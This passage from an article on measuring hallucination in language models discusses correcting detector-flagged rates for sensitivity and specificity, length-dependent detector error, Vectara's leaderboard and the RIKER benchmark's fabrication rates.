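The correction is very sensitive to specificity when hallucinations are rare. With a flagged rate of 20.3% and a sensitivity of 0.83, the estimated true rate depends on specificity as follows:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.8% |
| 0.83 | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.5% |
| 0.79 | −1.1% |

A few hundred human-labelled outputs are too few to estimate specificity this precisely. With 200 clean outputs, an estimate of 0.83 has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A negative rate is at least a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong, but a rate of 0.5% or 7.8% looks reasonable.

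The correction also becomes unreliable when the detector is barely better than chance. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is then close to zero, so any error is magnified. For a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.55, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

A more serious problem for long sources is that the detector's accuracy may change with length, as it does for several of the detectors in earlier sections. Suppose the true rate is 5% at every length and sensitivity stays at 0.83, but specificity falls from 0.83 on short sources to 0.70 on long ones. The flagged rate on long sources is then 33%, and correcting it with the short-source figures gives an estimated true rate of 24%. The model would appear to hallucinate almost five times as often on long documents as on short ones. This effect could explain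 some of the rise in hallucination rate with article length on Vectara's leaderboard.

The detector's accuracy can also differ from one model's outputs to another's. If it doesn't, correcting for the detector's errors leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, and the leaderboard is useful even with an imperfect detector. But a detector that has trouble with paraphrase will raise more false alarms for a model that rewrites the source in its own words than for one that copies phrases from it. This might partly explain why some small models outrank much stronger ones, though the stronger models may also add more unsupported content.

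The solution is to have people label a random sample of outputs for each model and length range, and to estimate the detector's errors separately for each combination. The sample has to include outputs that the detector passed. In the example, only 17 of 1,594 passed outputs contain a hallucination, so an annotator would have to check about 94 of them to find each one. Hardly anyone could do that much reading with book-length sources.

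### Exact answers or realistic writing

RIKER largely avoids this problem because a program checks each answer against a database, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the documents get longer. However, RIKER's fabrication rate covers only questions about facts that are absent from the documents. A rate of 25% means that a model invents an answer to a quarter of those questions. If they make up 10% of real questions, these inventions affect 2.5% of all answers. Wrong answers to the other questions are additional, and RIKER's score for those counts a wrong rent and an unnecessary "Unknown" as the same mistake, although only the wrong rent is unsupported content.

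The documents are also narrow. Templates produce leases that state each fact plainly, so labelling involves few of the judgement calls that make summaries difficult to label, such as how to treat a fair generalisation or a true detail from outside the source. Roig accepts this and describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for real use.

The two kinds of measurement can give very different results. Vectara names IBM's Granite 4 among the models not far behind the leader, with few hallucinations in its summaries. In Roig's 2026 study, the three Granite 4 models fabricated answers to between 43% and 78% of the absent-fact questions at 32K, among the worst results of the 35 models. Both results could be right. A model that writes a summary chooses what to include and can stay close to the source's wording, while a question about a tenant who doesn't exist asks for a fact that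 the model could supply only by inventing it. Vectara's leaderboard, though noisy, is the more relevant test for someone who needs summaries, but it would be a mistake to rely on it when building a tool that answers questions about contracts.

Documents built from known facts could also help calibrate detectors. Given a list of every fact in a 200K-token collection, a program could generate any number of supported and unsupported claims about it. These claims could be used to measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity at each length without human readers. The results would hold only for short claims about templated text, but they would show whether a detector's false alarms increase with length, information the correction formula requires.
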